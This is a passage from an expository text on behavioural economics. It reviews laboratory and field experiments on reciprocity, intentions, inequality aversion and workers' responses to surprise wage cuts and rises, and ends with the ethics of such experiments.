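The most direct way to separate the theories is to keep the payoffs the same and let chance decide for the leader. Falk and colleagues did this with the moonlighting game. In one treatment, the leader chose how much to take or pass. In the other, an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice beside each follower to set the amount. The odds matched the choices leaders had made in Bonn, with a 7 per cent chance of taking the maximum of 6 and a 24 per cent chance of passing the maximum. Followers in both treatments saw these odds, so they had no reason to expect worse outcomes from the dice than from a human leader.

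Followers' rewards and punishments were substantially weaker when a roll of the dice replaced the leader's choice. If followers cared only about payoffs, they would have responded the same way in both treatments. With the dice, 30 per cent of followers behaved selfishly throughout, while nobody did when leaders chose. But followers as a group still rewarded and punished to some extent after a dice roll, which a model based only on intentions cannot explain. Falk and colleagues conclude that followers respond to both intentions and unequal payoffs, as in Falk and Fischbacher's model.

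Each follower stated a response to every possible choice, so the data also show how individuals responded. When leaders chose, 40 per cent of followers both rewarded and punished, 21 per cent only rewarded and 15 per cent only punished. People like Boris, who repay generosity but do not punish, are therefore fairly common.

In *Hurting Hurts More Than Helping Helps* (2002), Theo Offerman asked whether intentions matter more for harm than for help. Subjects were 67 per cent more likely to respond in kind to an intentional hurtful choice than to an unintentional one. For helpful choices, the difference was only 25 per cent. Offerman suggests that people interpret events in their own favour, which would make them readier to blame others for harm than to credit them for help.

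Falk and colleagues had two objections to an earlier version of this study. Rewards greatly increased the players' combined earnings, so some subjects may have given them just to avoid missing that gain. These subjects would have rewarded helpful choices whether or not anyone intended them, which would make intentions seem less important for reward than they are. The random device also did not match the odds of human choices, so subjects may have reacted to the device itself. The 25 per cent figure may therefore be too low, and it is harder to say how the 67 per cent figure would change.

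Intention-based models also depend on beliefs that most experimenters never measure. Al-Ubaydli and Lee (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity*, tried to account for these beliefs using Falk and Fischbacher's model. In some cases they asked subjects what they thought the other player expected them to do, and in others they told subjects what the other player expected. The results depended somewhat on the method but largely agreed with Offerman's. When nobody had caused an inequality, however, subjects were more likely to reduce it by raising someone's payoff than by lowering someone's. People who merely dislike inequality seem to prefer helping the poorer player, so frequent punishment after a deliberate act suggests that more than inequality aversion is involved.

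Charness brought the question into the gift-exchange game with *Attribution and Reciprocity in an Experimental Labor Market* (2004), in which the employer, a random draw or a third party set the wage. Workers gave less effort at low wages if the employer had chosen the wage, but at high wages it made little difference who had chosen it. Inequality aversion can explain why workers responded to the wage in every treatment, but not why they gave less effort when the employer was responsible for a low wage.

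Falk and colleagues think the 1996 version of this experiment may have missed an effect at high wages. Employers could be more or less generous but could not take anything from the worker, so the difference between a kind and an unkind choice may not have been clear enough. Subjects also played ten rounds with different partners, and earlier rounds may have influenced later ones. At low wages, if the worker's best reply was the minimum effort, as in the standard game, then the lower effort was not costly retaliation.

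### Control games with no sign of revenge

Not every experiment found that intentions matter for punishment. In *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior*, Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj compared a moonlighting game in Amsterdam with two control games. Both players started with 10 euros, and the leader could give up to 10 or take up to 5. In one control game, only the leader decided, which showed how much leaders would give or take when nobody could respond. In the other, only the follower decided. Each pair began with the balances that a leader had created in the moonlighting game, but the experimenters did not tell them where the amounts came from.

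If followers in the moonlighting game return more money than people who face the same balances when no leader has chosen them, inequality aversion cannot explain the difference. Cox and colleagues found significant positive reciprocity by this measure but no significant negative reciprocity, the opposite of what Offerman's asymmetry would suggest. Leaders also did not seem to fear punishment.

The comparison for punishment depends on the pairs in which the leader took money, which limits what it can show. The payment procedure may also have mattered, since not even the experimenters could know what any individual had done. In Bonn, however, followers had still punished under similar secrecy.

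Cox and Deck found a similar result in a small ultimatum game. The first player could propose to split 10 dollars equally or to keep 8 and give 2. Of the 39 people who received an intentional offer of 2 dollars, 8 rejected it (21 per cent). When a coin flip determined the split, 3 of 13 rejected it (23 per cent). The coin-flip group was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a large effect of intentions.

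The same numbers are a problem for inequality aversion. Accepting 2 dollars when the other player gets 8 gives a utility of 2 − 6α, so a player with α above 1/3 should reject the offer. The threshold for punishing an unkind manager is the same, and workers did so in 53 per cent of cases. If α were a stable trait with a similar distribution among students everywhere, the rates of rejection and punishment should be close. The experiments differed in too many ways, including the number of rounds, for a proper test, but the gap suggests that the situation affects how much people mind being behind.

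Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher had found a clear effect of intentions in almost the same game in 2003. Their subjects responded to the 8–2 split in four versions that differed in what else the first player could have proposed. They rejected it more often when the alternative was an equal split than when the first player had no real choice. An inequality-averse player would have treated these cases alike. To test whether the results differed because Falk's subjects had stated their responses in advance, Cox and Deck had 30 new pairs do the same. Only 5 of the second players chose to punish, which ruled out that explanation. The experiments also differed in culture and privacy, but Cox and Deck stress that Falk's subjects considered all four versions together. People may pay more attention to what someone could have done when they see the alternatives side by side.

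### When the taker is poorer

Inequality aversion and reciprocity usually predict the same response because unkind leaders in most experiments end up richer than their victims. *Inequality Aversion and Reciprocity in Moonlighting Games* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2010) separates the two motives by giving the follower much more money at the start. The experiment took place at Royal Holloway, near London. In 23 pairs, the players started almost equal, with 17 units for the leader and 18 for the follower. In another 24 pairs, the follower started with 48. Leaders could take up to 9 units or send up to 9, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent.

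After a leader takes 9 from a follower with 48, the follower still has 39 and the leader has only 26. Punishing the leader would cost the follower money and widen the gap, so an inequality-averse follower should either do nothing or give the leader even more. Eight of the 24 followers clearly went against this prediction and punished. Seven of them punished every amount taken, and one punished only the largest. Two followers sent money to leaders who had taken from them, twelve did nothing, and the other two responded inconsistently.

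The experiment also allows a comparison between two situations with the same gap of 13 units but different histories.

| What the leader did | Follower has | Leader has | Followers who sent money | Did nothing | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent 3, almost equal start | 27 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Took 9, follower started richer | 39 | 26 | 3 | 12 | 9 |

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, followers should send the same amounts in both cases. The amounts they sent differed by a statistically significant margin, which is hard to explain without considering what the leader did. When the leader did the same thing in both treatments, followers' responses did not differ significantly, even though the payoff gaps were very different. Inequality still mattered somewhat, since followers almost never gave so much that they ended up poorer than the leader.

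Engelmann and Strobel conclude that inequality aversion has often predicted behaviour well because experimenters chose games in which the kind player is poor and the unkind player is rich. They concede that their design may favour reciprocity. It sets the desire to punish, which seems to be a robust motive, against a dislike of being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt assume is weaker than the dislike of being behind.

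The formal models of intentions also fit poorly. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, a follower who is still richer than the leader should regard even theft as kind, and should not punish it. In the simplest version of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, each additional unit of punishment is worth as much as the last, so followers should punish as much as possible or not at all, but most chose something in between. A model by Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj fits better. In it, people become more generous toward someone who has improved their position relative to the starting point, and less generous toward someone who has worsened it. Of the 16 followers who both rewarded and punished (leaving out one who seemed confused), 13 switched between the two at the point where the leader neither took nor sent anything.

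But a starting point depends partly on how the experimenter describes the game. The leader could instead start with 26 units and the follower with 39. The leader could then send up to 18 units, and the experimenters would triple only the amount above 9. The possible outcomes would be the same, but a leader who sent nothing would no longer seem to be stealing. Engelmann and Strobel expect followers to respond quite differently. They also ask what a neutral wage would be in a gift-exchange game, which, unlike the moonlighting game, has no obvious point at which the employer neither gives nor takes.

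### Giving because it is awkward to refuse

Followers may also respond because refusing would be embarrassing. Van der Weele and colleagues looked for this motive by letting followers blame a computer, and found little sign of it. Malmendier, te Velde and Weber (2014), in *Rethinking Reciprocity*, gave people a more complete way to avoid embarrassment. At the University of California, Berkeley, one student first decided whether to share 1 of 2 dollars with another. The roles then switched, and the second student could share 10 dollars. Some of these second students could also opt out and keep all 10 dollars without the first student ever finding out about the second stage. A comparison group played only the 10-dollar stage.

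| Before the 10-dollar decision | Average shared, no way out | Average shared, with option to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.00 | $1.21 |
| Other student shared $1 | $2.39 | $1.71 |
| Other student kept $2 | $0.70 | $0.31 |

People shared less in all three situations when they had the option to leave, and 29 per cent less after a kind act. Some people who seem to be repaying kindness would therefore rather avoid the decision. But social pressure does not explain the additional sharing that kindness produced. After a kind act, people shared 39 cents more when they had to decide, though this difference could be due to chance, and 50 cents more when they could leave. Malmendier and colleagues conclude that researchers who ignore social pressure will overestimate how much people like to give, but will estimate the effect of kindness roughly correctly.

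The response to unkindness is larger, and inequality aversion can explain only a small part of it. After the first student kept 2 dollars, the second needed to give only 4 dollars, rather than 5, to make their earnings equal. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people who dislike being ahead strongly enough to share would make the payoffs equal, and everyone else would give nothing. Average sharing should then fall by a fifth, from 2.00 to 1.60 dollars, but it fell to 0.70 dollars.

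However, the second student could not take away the 2 dollars that the first had kept. Selfish first students therefore still ended up with 22.5 per cent of all the money on average, compared with 20 per cent for recipients in the one-stage game. Sharing less also cost the second student nothing, so the result is evidence that people withdraw kindness, but not that they will pay to retaliate.

### When outcomes matter more

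In the experiments so far, a leader either chose the outcome or had no choice at all. At work, people often try to help and fail, or do little and get lucky. Dato and Friehe (2024), in *Reciprocity*, studied such cases in an online version of the moonlighting game with 549 subjects. The leader chose between two lotteries over the same two outcomes. One outcome gave the leader 14 points and the follower 10, and the other gave the leader 10 and the follower 18. A kind leader gave the follower an 80 per cent chance of getting 18 points, and an unkind leader only 20 per cent. After learning the leader's choice and the result, the follower had to spend points to reward or punish.

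The table shows the average change that followers made to the leader's earnings, calculated from Dato and Friehe's estimates.

| Leader's choice | Worse outcome for follower | Better outcome for follower |
|---|---|---|
| Unkind | −3.8 | −0.8 |
| Kind | −2.6 | +0.8 |

On average, a kind choice earned the leader 1.34 more points from the follower, while a good outcome earned 3.19 more. Leaders who chose kindly but had a bad outcome did worse than leaders who chose unkindly but had a good one. About 45 per cent of followers responded to both the choice and the outcome, 29 per cent only to the outcome and 2 per cent only to the choice.

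The negative numbers make followers look more hostile than they were, because followers could not leave the leader's earnings unchanged. Their cheapest option was to spend 1 point to reduce the leader's earnings by 3, and selfish followers chose it every time. Followers had the same options in all four cases, so this does not affect the comparison between choices and outcomes.

The comparison is uneven because the outcome changed the follower's earnings by 8 points, while the leader's choice changed the follower's expected earnings by only 4.8. Followers' responses per point were about 0.40 to the outcome and 0.28 to the choice. With this adjustment, outcomes still mattered more, but by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 2.4.

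Dato and Friehe offer a similar explanation for why earlier experiments found stronger effects of intentions. Leaders in their own experiment could only shift the odds between two outcomes. In a 2007 experiment by Charness and Levine, an employer chose a high or low wage, and chance could then move either to the same intermediate level. The worst outcome after a high wage was as good as the best outcome after a low one, so the employer's choice was a much better guide to how the worker would fare. Workers responded more to the choice than to luck. In the dice treatment of Falk and colleagues, the leader was a bystander, and followers may have seen little point in correcting a purely random result. Their responses to mild good and bad luck differed by only about 0.09 points.

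Dato and Friehe also found that followers gave large rewards mainly when kind intentions and good outcomes were both present, perhaps because either an unkind choice or a bad result gave them an excuse not to give. In Offerman's earlier experiment, intentions mattered more after harm than after help.

*The Benefits of Intentions* (Banuri, Brunnschweiler and Karapetyan, 2026) also points away from Offerman's result. In its experiment, a firm used either a clean technology or a dirty one that earned more but caused harm. The firm chose the technology in one treatment, and chance determined it in the other. Consumers could then give money to the firm or take money from it. They punished firms that caused harm whether or not the firm had chosen to. On average, they gave money to firms that had deliberately avoided harm, and treated them much more leniently than firms that had avoided it by luck.

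Banuri and colleagues conclude that outcomes drive punishment, while intentions matter when a firm prevents harm. This may depend on the form of punishment they allowed. In games where people can give or take, players usually keep what they take, rather than paying to destroy another player's money. Consumers who had suffered harm may therefore have wanted compensation, which would give them less reason to consider whether the harm was deliberate.

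## Wage cuts and wage rises in paid work

In most jobs, a practical answer to Engelmann and Strobel's question about what counts as a neutral wage is the worker's *reference wage*, which is the pay they expect or feel entitled to. Workers compare offers with this wage, so the same amount can seem like a gift if it is above the reference wage or an insult if it is below. Economists who hire people for a real task can therefore advertise one wage, pay more or less, and measure how much work people do to test whether they still react more strongly to unkindness than to kindness when effort means typing or stuffing envelopes rather than picking a number from a table.

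### What workers expect

A worker's history with an employer largely determines the reference wage. In *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market*, Fehr, Goette and Zehnder describe surveys by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler about a firm that could hire similar workers for less because unemployment had risen. Most people thought it unfair for the firm to cut a current employee's wage. But if that employee left, most found it acceptable to pay the lower wage to a replacement, who had no past wage at that firm to lose.

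People also react differently to the same loss of pay depending on how it happens. Fehr and colleagues report that people judge a pay change by what the wage will buy as long as the nominal wage is rising, but see a nominal cut as distinctly more unfair. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Free download* (2022), an economist describes running a laboratory experiment with Dan Houser in which some employers cut wages during a simulated recession. Workers retaliated by shirking so much that the employers would probably have earned more by leaving wages alone. Workers reacted much less when inflation reduced the value of an unchanged wage.

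### A surprise rise

Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, recruited 19 students at an American university to enter the details of library books into a database. Posters advertised a single six-hour job at 12 dollars an hour. Just before starting, nine of the students learned they would earn 20 dollars an hour instead. None of the 19 knew the job was an experiment.

| Time worked | Average books entered at $12 | Average books entered at $20 |
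|---|---|---|
| First 90 minutes | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Second 90 minutes | 40.5 | 44.9 |
| Third 90 minutes | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| Last 90 minutes | 39.6 | 40.3 |

Only the difference in the first 90 minutes was statistically significant. Over the whole day, the better-paid students entered about 10 per cent more books for 67 per cent more pay, so each book cost 67 cents in wages instead of 44.

Gneezy and List found a similar pattern among 23 students raising money door to door for a research centre. All of them expected $10 an hour, but 13 were paid $20. Before lunch, the better-paid students collected $11.00 an hour and the others $6.40. After lunch, the better-paid students collected $7.03 and the others $6.63.

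Thirteen of the 23 fundraisers returned the next day, and those on 20 dollars still collected no more than those on 10, which is evidence against the explanation that the better-paid students had tired themselves out in the morning. Gneezy and List suggest that the reference wage adapts, so that after a few hours 20 dollars no longer feels like a gift. They stress that their samples were small, and they did not test a wage cut.

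### The same surprise in both directions

*Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, 2010) used almost the same task to compare a wage rise with a wage cut. The researchers hired 68 students, in two waves in 2006 and 2008, to catalogue books at a German university for one day. The posters said that the hourly wage was "projected" to be 15 euros. When the students arrived, a research assistant told each of them that they would earn 10, 15 or 20 euros an hour. The assistant gave no reason for any change, and nobody asked for one.

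| Actual hourly wage | Workers | Average books entered | Entries without errors | Wage cost per book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 22 | 172.7 | 90% | €0.35 |
| €15, as advertised | 25 | 219.4 | 84% | €0.41 |
| €20 | 21 | 218.6 | 88% | €0.55 |

The group sizes come from the list of individual results, because the paper's text swaps the sizes of the cut and rise groups. The cut reduced output by 21 per cent and the rise had no effect. The gap between the 10-euro and 15-euro groups narrowed during the day, from 13 books in the first 90 minutes to 10 in the last, but remained significant throughout. Marechal, Puppe and Kube had reported the same asymmetry in *Putting reciprocity to work* (2006), before the second wave.

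The evidence that the cut reduced output is stronger than the evidence that the cut had a larger effect than the rise. The individual results are consistent with the rise having increased output by up to about 13 per cent. An ordinary test on these results gives about a 7 per cent chance of a difference at least this large between the two responses if a rise and a cut of 5 euros had equal and opposite effects.

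The choice of wages may also have contributed to the asymmetry. The students had earned about 10.50 euros an hour in their previous jobs, so 15 euros was already generous. In Akerlof and Yellen's theory, paying more than the fair wage brings no extra effort. Kube and colleagues cite a field experiment by Cohn, Fehr and Goette in which only workers who were dissatisfied with their basic wage worked harder after a rise. But in another experiment by Kube and colleagues, with an advertised wage of 12 euros, a 20 per cent rise also brought no significant gain in output, although a non-monetary gift of equivalent value raised it substantially. The students were also capable of producing more. In a revised version of the paper, Kube and colleagues report that workers with strong financial incentives produced much more.

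Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The students who received 10 euros earned about as much as they had before, and more than the usual 8 euros for student assistants, but they reacted to the wage as a loss because the posters had led them to expect 15.

The cut reduced the wage bill by a third and output by a fifth, so the wage cost per book fell. An employer who needs the same people the next day would also have to consider who might quit, which a one-day job cannot show.

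### Room to do less

In the standard laboratory game, a worker on a low wage usually gives the minimum effort already. The students on 15 euros were far above any minimum. They entered 219 books on average without anyone watching their speed, while one student in the 10-euro group entered only 79 and still received the full day's pay. Workers who felt cheated therefore had plenty of room to reduce their effort. Kube and colleagues compared output after the wage cut and the wage rise with output at the expected wage, so they could observe the responses to low and high pay separately.

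This comparison does not show that workers gave up anything to hurt their employer. A student who types slowly loses nothing and has an easier day, whereas a worker in Lisbon who chose low effort lost money. Economists also cannot calculate excess effort here, because nobody knows how many books a purely selfish student would enter. Boris, who repays generosity but bears no grudges, might work hard for 15 euros and slow down for 10, and Clara might do the same but slow down out of anger.

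The errors suggest that most of the students whose pay was cut were not trying to damage the catalogue. They could have typed nonsense, but they made fewer mistakes than the other students, which Kube and colleagues attribute to their slower typing. Output fell by 21 per cent, or by about 15 per cent if only error-free entries are counted.

Several other motives could produce the same slowdown:

- *Disappointment.* Students who had counted on 90 euros for the day and learned they would get 60 may have been too dispirited to concentrate. A passing mood would probably have faded more than it did, but six hours is a short time in which to recover.
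- *A broken promise.* The employer had itself announced the 15 euros. Students may have objected to its failure to keep its word more than to the wage, and Kube and colleagues describe the loss of trust as a key part of any wage cut.
- *A low wage.* Some students may have thought that 10 euros deserved less work than 15, whatever the posters had promised. A group hired at an advertised 10 euros would have helped to test this, although a lower advertised wage might have attracted different people.

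Self-interest is harder to rule out in studies of ongoing jobs, such as Lee and Rupp's work on flight delays after airlines cut pilots' pay. Workers may slow down to pressure the firm into restoring their pay, or because a worse-paid job is less worth keeping. Kube and colleagues largely ruled out both motives by making clear that they would not hire anyone again.

### Larger tests

The largest of these experiments found no asymmetry because neither wage cuts nor wage rises had an effect. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021) hired 446 temporary workers in Chicago to stuff envelopes for charities in ten 20-minute batches. For the last two batches, one group again received the 7 dollars per batch that the charity had paid earlier, while others received 14 dollars, 3 dollars, or 7 dollars and a gift-wrapped thermos.

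The rise increased output by only 0.4 envelopes per batch, which could easily be chance, and the cut left it essentially unchanged. DellaVigna and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than 4.4 per cent after the cut, far smaller than the 21 per cent fall in Germany. The result also conflicts with Kessler's (2013) remark in *When will there be Gift Exchange?* that studies of surprise wage cuts consistently find lower effort.

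The Chicago cut was milder. It cost each worker 8 dollars out of a day's pay of 60 to 70, while the German students lost a third of theirs. The work schedule had listed the pay for the last two batches as still to be decided, so the charity broke no promise. Pay had also varied from batch to batch all day, which gave workers a less definite reference wage. Assistants counted each worker's envelopes after every batch, whereas the German students worked alone at a computer that silently recorded their entries. The two results are compatible if workers punish broken promises more than low pay, but any of the other differences could also explain them.

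The number of envelopes stuffed may also be a poor measure of workers' feelings. When DellaVigna and colleagues paid 20 cents per envelope instead of nothing, output rose by only 12 per cent. If pay has so little effect on output, even a large change in goodwill might hardly affect it. They therefore ran two more experiments that measured whether people would stay on after finishing a job. In one, workers who had completed two hours of data entry could continue for up to an hour without pay. They stayed 2.5 minutes on average, but about 8 minutes if they had just received an unexpected 15 dollars. Neither experiment included a wage cut, so there is no comparable figure for resentment.

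DellaVigna and colleagues also show why equal changes in output need not reflect equal changes in goodwill. Suppose a worker's cost of effort rises exponentially, and let A be the value the worker places on each unit of effort for the employer. With no payment per unit, effort *e* then satisfies

A₁ / A₀ = exp[γ(e₁ − e₀)]

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the change in pay, and γ measures how fast the cost of effort climbs. Doubling A raises effort by a certain amount, and halving it lowers effort by the same amount. If a rise increased goodwill by 50 per cent and a cut reduced it by 50 per cent, effort would fall 1.7 times as much after the cut as it rose after the rise. This could account for part of the asymmetry in Germany, though not for a rise that had no effect at all. In an earlier version of their paper, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that positive reciprocity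 toward gifts of money may, if anything, be larger than negative.

*Gift Exchange in the Workplace* reports another test of wage rises, which addressed eight problems that could have distorted earlier results, including small samples, insufficient rises, tired workers and hopes of being rehired. Data-entry workers did not work harder for higher fixed wages, although they did when their pay depended on output. Workers who behaved generously in laboratory games did not do so on the job. The evidence that a cash rise alone brings little extra productivity is therefore fairly strong, while the evidence on cuts is mixed.

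### Rich firms and wasted effort

Kessler ran laboratory experiments to find out why workers repay high wages more reliably in the laboratory than in the field. In most laboratory games, a generous employer ends up much poorer than the worker. Kessler calculates that in the 1993 game, a worker who received a wage of 72 and gave minimum effort ended up with 46 units, while the employer had 5.4. Engelmann and Ortmann had already pointed out that helping such an employer also cost the worker little. In a field experiment, a student who catalogues books for a university has no reason to think the employer is poor, and may not know what the extra work is worth.

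Kessler added a random event between the wage offer and the worker's choice of effort, so that the same offer could come from an employer who turned out to be rich or poor. This separated the employer's wealth from the generosity of the wage. Workers were less likely to reciprocate a good wage when the employer was richer than they were, or when their effort produced less benefit for its cost. In a second experiment, they were also less likely to reciprocate when they had options that let them take advantage of the employer.

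These results help explain why wage rises achieve so little outside the laboratory, but they explain less about wage cuts. An employer's wealth weakens one motive for rewarding the employer, since the worker's gift no longer reduces inequality. It might also strengthen the motive for punishment, because a worker who dislikes having less than the employer would want to narrow the gap. If so, a rich employer would face more resentment and receive less gratitude than employers in the standard game. Kessler's experiments concerned gift exchange and did not test this.

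### When the two sides expect different wages

An employer who wants to be generous has to guess the worker's reference wage. Bejarano, Corgnet and Gómez-Miñambres (2021), in *Labor contracts, gift-exchange and reference wages*, study what happens when economic conditions change and the guess becomes harder. In their model, the effort a worker feels obliged to give is

e = √(w − r) if the wage w is above the reference wage r, and 0 otherwise.

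The worker gives a fixed fraction of the effort they feel obliged to give, and this fraction is smaller if the work is more tiring. Suppose the employer thinks the reference wage is 100 and pays 125. A worker with the same reference wage sees a gift of 25 and feels obliged to give an effort of 5. A worker whose reference wage is 116 sees a gift of only 9 and feels obliged to give 3. If the worker's reference wage is 125 or more, the worker gives nothing, although the employer still believes the offer was generous.

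Bejarano and colleagues expect self-serving bias to cause disagreements about fair wages. When work becomes more valuable, workers think they deserve a raise, while employers think last month's wage is still fair. When it becomes less valuable, employers think a wage cut is fair, while workers want to keep last month's wage. Either change can therefore damage the relationship.

One experiment involved 96 students at an American university. In each round, an employer offered a fixed wage, and the worker then had seven minutes to add up tables of numbers or browse the web. Each correctly added table earned the employer 60 cents in the first round. In the second round, that amount fell to 20 cents, stayed at 60 or rose to 100.

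Employers paid about $2.20 in the first round. In the second, they paid $2.11 if the value had not changed, $2.24 if it had risen, and $1.25 if it had fallen. They thus passed decreases in value on to workers but kept most of the benefit of increases. Workers did less after the wage cuts, and gift exchange was strongest when conditions stayed the same.

Another possible explanation for the drop in effort after bad news is that a table worth 20 cents is a poor gift. That cannot explain why gift exchange was also weaker after good news, when each table was worth more than before. However, neither result shows retaliation. Workers in the model do nothing at any wage up to the reference wage, so they make the same choice whether the wage is slightly or far below it, as in the Vienna game.

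### What experimenters may do to workers

Wage cuts are harder to study than wage rises for ethical reasons. A field experiment works best if the workers do not know they are in one, so they cannot agree in advance to lose money. An experimenter who advertises a wage without intending to pay it is also lying to them. Kube and colleagues described the wage as "projected" on their posters to raise expectations without cheating anyone.

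The experimenters also kept the reduced wage above the usual rate for student assistants, so that nobody would leave for a better job. This protected the students from a bad wage, but it required a high advertised wage, which may be why the rise to 20 euros had no effect. In Chicago, the workers learned in advance that part of their pay was undecided, which was fairer to them but made the cut less insulting.

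Experimenters can hardly take wage cuts much further. Cutting the wages of people who depend on a job could harm them, and a cut severe enough to provoke sabotage would also put the employer at risk. A consent form that warned workers of a possible cut would remove the deception, but it would also lower the wage they expected.
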